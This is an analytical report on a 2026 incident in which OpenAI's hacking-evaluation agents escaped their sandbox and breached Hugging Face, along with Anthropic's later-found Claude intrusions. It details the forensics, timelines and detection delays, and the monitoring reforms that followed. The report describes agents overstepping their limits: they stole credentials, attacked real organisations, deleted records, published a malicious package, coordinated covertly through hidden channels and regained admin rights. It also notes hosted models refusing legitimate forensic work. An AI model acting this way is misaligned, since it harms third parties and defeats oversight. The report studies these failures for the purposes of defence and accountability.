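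Even an action confirmed as successful may have achieved little. OpenAI describes an agent that ran code on one of Hugging Face's worker machines and took the machine's temporary credentials. The agent could use them to look up that machine's own entry in the cluster, but the cluster denied its requests for wider lists and stored secrets. An investigator who recorded only "agent stole working cluster credentials" would be correct but would give a poor idea of the damage. It is better to record separately what the agent tried, what it could read, what it changed and what it copied out.

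The companies used the same kind of join to connect their investigations on 20 July. The stolen credentials were the first match. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face then reported two more matches from its own investigation: the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the account on an outside platform where the agents had stored their files. An unrelated intruder might have stolen the same credentials, but would be very unlikely to have left the other two traces.

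### What Hugging Face recovered

Hugging Face's replay of the intrusion gives a total of 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups, an average of 2.8 actions per group. The agents' work was therefore less repetitive than the total might suggest. noze gives the count for each day.

| Day, July 2026 (UTC) | Actions recovered | Share | Main activity |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Thursday 9, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 21% | Leaving the sandbox, setting up a way to send commands |
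| Friday 10 | 1,135 | 6% | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | 44% | Taking over machines, clusters and network access |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | 22% | Using stolen credentials, reaching source code |
| Monday 13, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 6% | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

Most of this detail comes from the agents' own logs, which Hugging Face retrieved from the test application at Modal. In the passage Schneier quotes, the company says it matched these logs with shell commands and with entries the agents had submitted to the test application, and then with its own records from the dataset service.

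Without the agents' logs, Hugging Face would still have had its own records of the uploads, the processes on its worker machines and the secrets retrieved from its clusters. It would have known much less about 9 and 10 July, when the agents were mostly working elsewhere. It might have been unable to read the encoded data, since the key came from those logs. In that case, about three quarters of the secrets it eventually found would have stayed hidden, and it could not have listed the credentials the agents held. The practical harm might have been limited, because the company was replacing credentials widely as a precaution, but it could have told customers much less about what the intruder had taken.

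The total of 17,613 is a minimum, because Hugging Face retrieved only some of the logs and the agents did not send everything through that one machine. OpenAI describes an agent that reached Hugging Face's public interface through a website screenshot service. The agent had the service's browser fetch the data, then read the answer from the screenshot. Agents also downloaded a private 731-megabyte file twice, once to the machine at Modal and once through Artifactory. The Modal machine's logs should contain the first download, but there is no reason to expect them to contain the second.

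Swarm traces decoded 80,000 pieces of attack code, but that figure is no better as a count of actions, because one script can carry out dozens of actions and an agent may write a script without ever running it. The pieces matched what Hugging Face already had, so the logs from the Modal machine probably did not leave out a whole branch of the attack.

### Language models as analysts

Hugging Face ran analysis agents built on language models over the whole action log. The agents rebuilt the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials involved and separated real effects from distractions. The company first tried commercial models hosted by their providers, but the work required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused a large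 part of the work.

Providers may struggle to tell investigators from attackers because both may send the same text. An investigator pastes in a scrambled attack script and asks for a readable version with each step explained. An attacker might make the same request to understand someone else's script or repair a broken one. According to noze, the safeguards treat analysing an attack the same as carrying one out. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models and was passing its experience on to the providers.

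The team moved to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. According to noze, the team used a version from the chip company Nvidia that stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. The model worked out the scrambling scheme, decoded the stored pieces and helped to build an interface for browsing the agents' actions. Running it in-house also kept the attack data, including the credentials, inside the company. This is a considerable advantage even when a hosted model can do the work, because intrusion logs can contain passwords that still work.

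Hugging Face wrote that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, which is plausible. At one minute per action, a person would need 294 hours, or about 37 eight-hour shifts, to read the whole log. Reading one example from each of the 6,280 groups would take 105 hours, or 13 shifts. Grouping alone therefore cuts the reading by almost two thirds, and ordinary software can do much of the grouping without a language model.

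The "hours" cover only the log analysis. The whole investigation took about two weeks, and people still had to check credentials, inspect source code and agree on the findings. Hugging Face made its first announcement on 16 July, three days after the last recorded action, while it was still assessing whether the agents had reached customer data. It published the detailed timeline on 27 July.

The company's July statement gives no error rate, and a single overall rate might not be very useful anyway. Suppose a model has to identify the 56 actions that copied data from Hugging Face. If it wrongly labelled 1% of the other 17,557 actions as theft, it would produce about 176 false reports, or about three for every real theft. Its overall accuracy would still be about 99%, and so would the accuracy of a model that never labelled any action as theft.

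Checking a random sample by hand would reveal little about the thefts the model missed, because 300 random actions would include about one of the 56. An analyst would do better to review everything the model labels as a success, and then look for missed thefts in a different record, for example by checking whether each large outgoing transfer in the network log appears in the model's timeline.

### Evidence that misled the investigators

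Hugging Face's staff had trouble telling leftover test code from rootkits, because code for practising attacks has to do many of the same things as real attacks. According to iTnews, they rebuilt every system where they could not tell the difference. They rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies, which took longer than expected.

That was probably the right choice despite the expense, because mistaking a rootkit for practice code leaves the intruder in place, which is worse than rebuilding a machine unnecessarily after mistaking practice code for a rootkit. But the third is a poor measure of how much the agents took over, because it includes an unknown number of machines that were only suspicious.

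The logs also contained material that the agents had made up. For this reason Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, prefers rebuilding from clean copies to reconstructing an attack path that may be partly imaginary. Rebuilding is a sound way to remove an intruder, but investigators still have to reconstruct the attack to learn which credentials the agents copied from the old machine and whose data they read there.

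In its statement of 16 July, Hugging Face called some of the activity "decoy", which suggests that the intruder was trying to mislead. The later timeline, as quoted by skybrian, attributes the noise to thousands of failed attempts. When an agent makes one clever move and nine pointless ones, the nine are at least as likely to be failed attempts as deliberate decoys.

Hugging Face also revised its findings after publishing them. Forlini reports that the company updated the timeline on 29 July to make clear that the agents had got into a customer's application at Modal, not into Modal's own systems. The extract that skybrian posted lacks this clarification, so it is probably from the earlier version. In it, Hugging Face states that the only customer content the agents reached was test solutions in five datasets. In the newer version, which Schneier quotes, Hugging Face still counts five datasets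 but says only that their names and files "suggest a connection" to the tests.

Summaries can introduce errors. noze writes that the agents reached 181 devices on Hugging Face's private network, while Hatagale, working from the same timeline, reports 181 enrolments in that network over the campaign. The first would mean that the agents could see much of the company's equipment, but the second could mean that one program kept reconnecting. A damage assessment that relies on this number should take it from the network's own enrolment log.

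### Two timelines of one intrusion

OpenAI's August 2026 report includes a table of key events, which readers can compare with Hugging Face's timeline. The table below uses the clock times that noze reports for Hugging Face.

| Event (UTC) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest activity on the internet | 9 July, 02:28 (first recovered action) | 8 July, 00:06 (first outside website reached) |
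| Full control inside the application at Modal | 9 July, 04:01 | 9 July, 11:34 |
| Joining Hugging Face's private network | 11 July, 21:23 (a Hugging Face machine) | 12 July, 22:59 (the machine at Modal) |
| Administrator rights over clusters | 11 July, 22:43 | Around midnight on 11 July |
| Last action against Hugging Face | 13 July, 14:14 | 13 July, 00:54 (last one in the table) |

The two accounts agree that the agents used a malicious dataset to get into the worker machines, stole credentials there, moved into the clusters and the private network, and copied source code. The accounts also agree that the agents started on Hugging Face's internal systems on 11 July and were still active on 13 July.

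This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate investigations. Forlini reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. Hugging Face also refers readers to OpenAI's announcement for the escape from the test environment, so both documents rely on OpenAI's evidence for that part. OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI. HiddenLayer and Swarm traces collected their material independently of both companies, and that material can confirm which tools the agents used, but not how much damage they did inside Hugging Face.

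Some of the gaps in the table are easy to explain. OpenAI's record starts earlier because the company could see the agents before they reached the machine at Modal. The two times for joining the private network refer to different machines. OpenAI lists only key events, so the omission of the last 13 hours from its table doesn't contradict Hugging Face.

The times for taking control at Modal are harder to reconcile. noze reports that the agents were running commands with full rights at 04:01, while OpenAI reports that they first ran any code on that machine at 08:30 and gained full control at 11:34. A time-zone mistake would not normally explain either gap, because neither is a whole number of hours. OpenAI's own table also shows agents sharing full instructions for attacking the application at 03:32. One of them probably used the instructions soon afterwards, in a run that OpenAI's search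 missed. Hugging Face's time is probably the better one because it comes from the attacked machine.

The accounts also differ on how much access the agents gained to the clusters, and when. noze reports that a single credential gave them administrator rights over several clusters at 22:43. Hatagale adds that they gained those rights on two clusters within one second. OpenAI says that what appears to be the same credential was stolen "shortly before midnight" and gave the agents administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, which they used to read its inventory. OpenAI may be describing what the agents did with the credential, while Hugging Face was describing what it allowed. That would explain the difference in scope, but not the gap of about an hour between the reported times.

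Accounts of what happened to Hugging Face's source code also appear to conflict. noze reports that the agents had write access but that a review found no unauthorised changes or branches. According to OpenAI, agents modified a private repository, proposed a change and got the automatic build system to contact an outside address. Nobody merged or released the change, and its branch no longer exists. Both accounts can be true if the review examined the code after the branch was deleted. Similarly, Hatagale's statement that access controls denied every real change can only apply to the cloud provider's controls, because OpenAI confirms that agents created new containers in Hugging Face's clusters.

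The two companies' evidence gives a fuller account of how the attack ended when combined. noze notes that Hugging Face had cut the agents' network access before the last recorded action on 13 July. METR (2026) describes the attack as winding down after many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July. The drop from 3,892 actions on Sunday to 1,130 on Monday may therefore have resulted as much from the test's schedule as from Hugging Face's defence. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own logs, because an agent that has finished looks the same there as one that has lost its connection.

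### When "no evidence" is the finding

Both companies report what they did not find, but the evidence for some of these statements is stronger than for others. Hugging Face's check of its software packages against their digital fingerprints is strong evidence that they were unchanged, because a changed package would almost certainly have failed. The claim that network logs rule out bulk copying is also fairly strong, but it covers only one database, so it does not conflict with OpenAI's entry for 00:54 on 13 July, which records large-scale copying of source code.

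OpenAI has weaker evidence for one finding about its own systems. Agents replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory with one they controlled, so that a test machine would run it. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any machine had fetched or run the false image. A fetch should normally appear in Artifactory's log, but agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory on 13 July, and an intruder with those rights may be able to alter or delete log entries. A copy of the log on a separate server would make the finding much more reliable.

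The more likely a search was to find evidence of an action, the more reassuring it is when it finds none. Suppose that before searching the logs, an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent copied a certain file. If the logs would record such a copy nine times out of ten, and they show none, the chance falls to 0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1%. If the logs cover only half of the ways to copy the file, it falls to about 5%. If nobody had switched on the relevant log, it stays at 10%, even though the investigator could truthfully report finding no evidence.

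The chance is hard for outside parties to estimate. OpenAI writes that it has not identified evidence of harm to the platform where the agents stored their files, beyond the agents' use of one customer's account. OpenAI could examine its own transcripts and the files in that account, but the platform's internal logs belong to the platform. OpenAI identifies the platform only as "Organization 1", so outsiders cannot ask the platform what its logs show.

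## Why did OpenAI take so long to see that its own evaluation was responsible?

OpenAI took about nine days to connect its agents with the intrusion, counting from their first access to Hugging Face's systems. In the seven weeks before that access, its staff had noticed the agents misbehaving on three occasions. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Wijk and colleagues say they covered 26 June to 13 July, though Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Both periods end before the week in which OpenAI made the connection, and Wijk and colleagues studied how the agents behaved, not how staff handled alerts.

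### From the first signs to the announcement

The last column counts calendar days from 11 July, when the agents first got data out of Hugging Face's production machines.

| Date, 2026 | Event | Days from first access |
|---|---|---:|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents on the internet without permission | −46 |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, which continues | −14 |
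| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over Artifactory | −6 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations | −4 |
| 11–13 July | Agents are inside Hugging Face's systems | 0 to 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 5 |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is affected | 6 |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network starts an investigation | 8 |
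| 20 July | The two companies match their evidence | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | 10 |

The trouble started in training, before the hacking test. On 12 May an agent that could not reach a protein database it needed left a note on Artifactory, the package service, asking whether any other agent had the file. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared Artifactory login, so they could do this without hacking. By 26 May agents had also exploited Artifactory to fetch pages from the internet. An internal team saw some of this at about that time, but OpenAI does not name the team or say whom the team told.

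The alert of 27 June concerned a port sweep, a quick check of many machines to see which accept a certain kind of connection. Intruders often begin with one. The agents had been administrators of Artifactory since the previous evening. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

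Late on 4 July the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. The next day responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised, unknown repositories, and plugins that could run commands. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC and had a rebuilt Artifactory online five and a half hours later, without the shared login and with the known weakness blocked. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July an agent had reached the internet again.

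OpenAI lists no further alert until 19 July. In those two weeks, agents took control of a machine that hosted their sandbox, broke into Hugging Face, stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens, and made themselves administrators again. The alert that finally started an investigation came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, 8 days and 7 hours after the first access to Hugging Face and almost six days after the last action recorded there. Hugging Face had noticed the same intrusion within 57½ hours, without any transcripts.

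Nearly all of the nine days had passed before anyone at OpenAI was investigating. Once staff were looking, they were fairly quick to find the match, which came on 20 July, at most 36 hours after the alert. This suggests that the evidence was not especially hard to interpret.

All three alerts came at weekends, on Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July. OpenAI does not say whether the timing affected its decisions.

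### How the two companies made the connection

A new attack by agents on OpenAI's own network triggered the alert of 19 July, which flagged unusual requests to identity systems by Artifactory's accounts. The alert had no obvious link to Hugging Face. Investigators tied the activity to ExploitGym and then examined an earlier run, in which agents had used a file on an outside storage platform to steal Artifactory's signing key. They traced the file to a single account on that platform, which the agents had used for storage. The files OpenAI preserved from that account included Hugging Face credentials.

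The 20 July match was based partly on these credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. It was also based on the storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory, both of which had come up in Hugging Face's investigation.

Neither company could have made this match alone. OpenAI's agents had collected at least 14 Hugging Face user tokens from the public internet, so a Hugging Face credential among their files did not prove a break-in. Only Hugging Face knew which credentials it had cancelled because of a break-in.

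Hugging Face had the hostname and the storage account, but neither clearly showed who was responsible. The account belonged to an unrelated customer of the platform whose password had leaked, so its name pointed to the wrong party. A hostname in an attacker's logs might belong to the attacker's own machine or to another victim, or an agent might have made it up. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname or how recognisable it was. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hugging Face said it learned of OpenAI's role only in the week of 20 July.

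OpenAI could have suspected its own evaluation without outside help, because the attack was in its transcripts, though it needed Hugging Face to confirm the match. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent's reasoning from 11 July: "Actual arbitrary command execution achieved on HF worker". A search for Hugging Face's name would also have returned many harmless mentions, since AI developers download models and data from the site all the time. But a search limited to that weekend and to words such as "exploit" would very likely have found lines like this one.

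### What caused the delay

OpenAI was slow partly because it did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations, although it used them in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work. Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* also reports, citing people familiar with the company's practices, that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the amount of data. The shared Artifactory login probably added to the delay, because a log that names the same account for every agent does not show which run a request came from. This is an inference from how the login worked, and OpenAI does not list it as a cause.

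Staff could see the agents' activity on 27 June and 5 July but treated it as a local problem both times, so poor visibility cannot explain what happened on those dates. OpenAI documents the decision to let the June run continue but gives no reason for it. The most likely reason is that a port sweep seemed normal in a test of hacking skill. A team that runs such tests sees attack commands every day, and most of them are what the test is meant to produce. But the agent's task in ExploitGym is to attack a practice target, not to scan the network around it, and staff could have seen that difference at the time.

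The evidence was much clearer on 5 July. The responders closed the route by which agents had become administrators and limited the requests that agents could make to Artifactory. These were sensible repairs to the service, but they did not address the agents' behaviour. Within two days OpenAI had similar agents working on similar tasks again, and those agents found a different flaw in Artifactory. Staff probably saw what happened on 5 July mainly as a fault in Artifactory, but this is again an inference, based on what they fixed and how soon they resumed the work.

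The best-documented cause is that findings did not reach the people who made decisions. At least two groups knew about the message board before July, the internal team in late May and the responders on 27 June. Yet OpenAI writes that neither the board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders in charge of detection and response when they handled the incident of 5 July. They were dealing with an administrator-level compromise, apparently without knowing that the agents had been cooperating for almost two months. The old messages were probably still in the storage that OpenAI preserved when it took Artifactory offline, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone read them that week.

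The last cause is entirely an inference. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have been responsible for checking whether an unknown agent attacking another company might be OpenAI's own. On 17 July, OpenAI approached Hugging Face as a possible victim. The announcement it was responding to described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, software that looked like a security-research tool, and an attack over a weekend. OpenAI had been running a security evaluation in large numbers of short-lived sandboxes that same weekend, and on 5 July its staff had discovered that agents had taken over one of its own servers. Many other people run such tools, so the description did not identify OpenAI, but it was specific enough to justify searching the transcripts. That search might have found the match two or three days sooner.

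### Would an earlier response have prevented the intrusion?

The independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching earlier activity by OpenAI's agents could have prevented the July intrusion. In *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, Wiedermann-Moeller describes evidence that the agents took over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event in its report, and neither side found evidence that the probing was part of the July attack.

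Blocking the routes that agents used in May or June would probably not have been enough. The July agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, and they exchanged messages in a new way, by writing them into folder names. Pausing the evaluations until someone understood the behaviour would have worked, at least until they resumed.

A response in May might have done more than one in July, because OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the attack during the weeks when agents could use the message board and the internet. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents became more common over one of the training runs, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Closing both channels in late May would have given the model less practice in using them. It is hard to say how much difference that would have made, since OpenAI also trained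 the model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Delay after the intrusion also caused further problems. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found the stolen signing key and related code, which earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. They used them to become administrators again. A clean-up on 13 or 14 July would have removed these files.

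### Did outside authorities alert OpenAI first?

Some press reports gave this impression. Paganini's *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected* (2026), a post on the blog Security Affairs, opens by saying that OpenAI discovered the breach "only after FBI involvement". Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* is more careful and says only that the hacked company had contacted the FBI by then.

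Both rely on a Reuters investigation from late July. In CTech's retelling, *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, Hugging Face had already called the FBI when OpenAI got in touch. Hugging Face's own statement confirms that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July. So the FBI probably knew about the intrusion before OpenAI knew of its own role. But nothing in the Reuters text suggests that the FBI told OpenAI anything, and Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI was involved, so it could not have told the FBI.

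Reuters could not establish what made OpenAI's staff search their logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. A month later, OpenAI said that an alert on 19 July had prompted the search. This explanation is believable because the alert concerned an attack that was still in progress, and the log evidence fits Reuters' dates. An outside tip would more likely have led staff to search for Hugging Face's name straight away.

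Reuters also reported that the two companies did not talk about the hack until about 20 July, but OpenAI says it inquired as a customer on 17 July. Both can be right if Reuters' sources meant the first conversation about OpenAI's responsibility. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them, so it is unclear whether the 20 July date is one of them.

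### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, one day after the match, and its full report on 26 August. The two differ on several points that affect how well the company seems to have performed.

| Subject | July account | August report |
|---|---|---|
| How OpenAI found out | Its security team discovered the activity internally | An alert about its own network on 19 July, then a match with Hugging Face's evidence |
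| Earlier warning signs | None mentioned | Late May, 27 June and 5 July |
| Test environment | "Highly isolated" | No direct internet access, but shared services that agents could use as a way out |
| Way into Hugging Face | Stolen credentials and unknown flaws | User tokens found online, used to upload datasets that exploited the converter |
| Length of the intrusion | Not given | 11 to 13 July |

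The first row matters most. According to OpenAI's August account, it caught its agents attacking OpenAI itself, six days after they had finished with Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI had described the break-in at Hugging Face and then written that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which a reader would naturally take to mean that it had caught the agents attacking Hugging Face.

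In July, The Record also noted that OpenAI had not said what data the agents reached or how long they had access, and that its description of the attack did not match Hugging Face's, in which the attack began with a malicious dataset. The August report reconciles the two accounts. The agents used exposed tokens to log in as ordinary users, which let them upload the malicious datasets.

OpenAI gave a partial account at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers disclosed the earlier attack on Artifactory there. According to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, officials also said that when they repaired the server in early July, they had not noticed the agents passing messages. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that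 staff did not notice for weeks. Three weeks after the conference, OpenAI disclosed that one team had noticed in May and that responders had noticed in June. The Black Hat statement may have been true of the people who repaired the server, but it left out colleagues who knew more.

OpenAI's wording still varied on 26 August. It wrote in that day's technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the blog post that they "should have".

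Critics saw the July announcement as marketing, and the security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that it was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". OpenAI labelled its July findings preliminary, and a company that publishes within a day of learning the facts will get some things wrong. That is a fair excuse for errors about the attack path, but a weaker one for omitting the 5 July incident, which involved the same server and evaluation and which OpenAI's own security staff had handled only 16 days earlier.

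### An ordinary security failure or a new kind of incident?

Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) calls the episode "a major security failure", and much of OpenAI's own evidence supports this. Many workloads shared one login. Untrusted programs could send requests to a server with internet access. Staff saw signs of an intruder moving through the network but let the run continue. When they later found an unauthorised administrator account, they restored the service within hours. A security team that suspected a human intruder would normally keep investigating until it knew how far the person had got, and would be unlikely to give that person access again two days later.

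OpenAI argues that agents can behave in ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising such behaviour may need several specialist teams. This is partly convincing, especially for May. An agent had used a login that OpenAI gave it to leave a note for another agent. A researcher might find that interesting, or annoying because it spoils an experiment, without thinking to call the security team. The security team might see a file written by an authorised account and find nothing to investigate.

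The argument is much less convincing for 5 July. An unauthorised administrator account on a company server is a security incident, whoever created it. Findings have also been lost between teams before. Hugging Face had a similar problem on the weekend of 11 July, when its system flagged the attack but probably rated it too low to page anyone. OpenAI's case was unusual because the intruder was also the company's experiment, so staff had reason to expect attack-like behaviour and to want the test to finish.

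### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models of its more capable Astra class, the requirement also covers any other use with tools. The monitors check for behaviour such as deception, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour.

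Staff who receive such a page have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. This reverses the practice of 27 June, when a run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

If both limits held, a pause would follow a flag within an hour. On 19 July, responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The theft is listed at 14:43, so a pause within an hour of the alert would have come more than an hour and a half earlier.

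The other changes deal with the remaining causes of delay to different degrees:

- For visibility, OpenAI is adding sensors on individual machines, a common standard of monitoring across its research systems, and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.
- For escalation, it is writing a protocol that lists which behaviours staff must report, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and which teams must take part. The protocol will also settle who may stop a run and who may approve its return.
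- For containment, it is building a tool that can halt all evaluations of a given type at once.

The rule might have changed the decision of 27 June, depending on how OpenAI rates severity. OpenAI lists violating a critical security boundary as an example of a severe alert. A port sweep during a hacking test might count as such a violation, or staff might again regard it as part of the test. OpenAI was still developing its severity levels when it published the report.

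The announced changes do not include a routine check of OpenAI's own evaluations when another organisation reports an attack by an unknown agent. Better monitoring should make such a check less necessary, but the check would have been useful on 16 July and would help with any intrusion that the monitors miss. In a separate case involving the software repository RubyGems, OpenAI's staff learned of their AI's role only after an outside group had found it, according to two people cited by Claims Journal. Tom Hegel of the security firm SentinelOne wants AI companies to publish more data when their agents affect other organisations' systems. This would let victims do some of the matching themselves.

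### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI states that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The first access to Hugging Face came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the alert would have had to go out before 04:38 UTC on 10 July.

The claim of "more than a day" is quite plausible and, if anything, modest. Agents had reached the internet 76 hours before the first access and restarted their message board about 60 hours before it. By OpenAI's account, they broke into a customer's application at Modal on 9 July. They also wrote openly about what they were doing. A monitor that paged staff at the first unauthorised internet access would have given them more than three days. OpenAI does not say which action would have triggered the page, or when.

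When OpenAI reviewed past transcripts, it used the investigation's findings to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the current monitor includes those improvements, its success on the July transcripts is little evidence of how well it would detect an attack that nobody has studied yet.

A fairer test would start with a version of the monitor from before 19 July. OpenAI would feed it the transcripts in the order the agents produced them, show it nothing from later hours, and record when it first paged someone. Running the current version on the same transcripts would show how much of the result comes from hindsight. OpenAI should then test both versions on incidents that their developers did not use for tuning, such as cases that outsiders discovered later. Someone outside OpenAI should choose those cases and keep the answers from the company.

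The test must also count false alarms. If OpenAI ran 100,000 agents a day and the monitor raised a false alarm for one in every 10,000, staff would get ten false pages a day. Those would take up to five hours of urgent checking, which a team could manage. At one in 500, there would be 200 false pages a day, and staff would soon start to dismiss them. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for its monitor.

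This rate is hardest to keep low in hacking evaluations, because nearly every run contains some kind of attack. OpenAI reports that the filters it uses for customers would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym output as unsafe, but a filter that flags hacking will also flag an agent doing the assigned task correctly. A useful monitor must distinguish attacks on the practice target from attacks on anything else, so the test should include many runs in which agents hacked only what they were told to hack.

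Even an accurate alert helps only if people act on it. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the right evaluation, but the run continued. OpenAI could test how people respond with unannounced drills, in which a harmless agent imitates an escape at, say, four o'clock on a Sunday morning and an observer measures how long someone takes to pause the run.

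## How were intrusions found that had gone unnoticed?

When OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic knew of no such intrusion by its own model, Claude. On Thursday 23 July, it began searching its past hacking evaluations for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have had no connection. By Friday it had found break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April.

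### Anthropic's search

In its disclosure of 30 July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that it searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found break-ins in six. It used AI agents to search the transcripts, which would have taken a person about 23,500 hours to read at ten minutes each. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on the first day, as soon as it saw transcripts that suggested an internet connection.

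All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises. As in ExploitGym, the model had to fetch a hidden "flag", but here the task was set in a fictional scenario. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access but didn't specify which systems were off limits. In a follow-up on 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

| Model | Date | What it reached | Found | Organisation told |
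|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | April 2026 or later | A company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data | 24 July | 27 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later | 15 machines that ran its malicious package, then a security company's database | 24 July | 27 July |
| An internal research model | April 2026 or later | A company's web application | 24 July | 27 July |
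| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Systems of outside parties | August | By 9 September |

Anthropic doesn't date the first three incidents separately. An intrusion in April would have gone undiscovered for roughly 12 to 16 weeks, and the one in January for six to eight months. Each run lasted only about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the agents had left these systems long before anyone looked.

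Anthropic sent its notices on Monday 27 July, three days after it had identified the incidents. By 30 July it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything. Elsewhere in the disclosure Anthropic writes more broadly that the affected organisations had not detected the activity, but its evidence covers only the two it reached. It doesn't say which two.

In the Opus 4.7 incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The agent had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. In September Anthropic added that the agent had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. If this company was one of the two that Anthropic reached, it lost records without detecting an intrusion.

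In the practice environment, Mythos 5 found instructions telling new staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but 15 machines had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. Credentials leaked from one machine, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's database.

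PyPI quickly noticed something, but removing a package does not undo a leak of credentials. PyPI also had no reason to connect this package with a test at Anthropic.

The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet after it failed to reach its practice target. It got into one company's application with credentials from an exposed debugging page and with SQL injection, which means entering database commands into a website's input fields. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

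### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, while it was assembling transcripts for METR, which had agreed to review the incidents independently. Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed a set of transcripts in which the agent also had internet access. One of them showed the January intrusion, in which the agent broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

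Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. Software first flagged the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed only the flagged transcripts.

This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the search, but four cases are too few to prove much. A search with only an 80% chance of catching each incident would still find all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Anthropic also already knew what these four looked like, so they should have been easier to find than an unfamiliar case.

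The phrase "similar or greater severity" also does not rule out less severe cases. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several groups of them. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. In *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, all incomplete and none processed.

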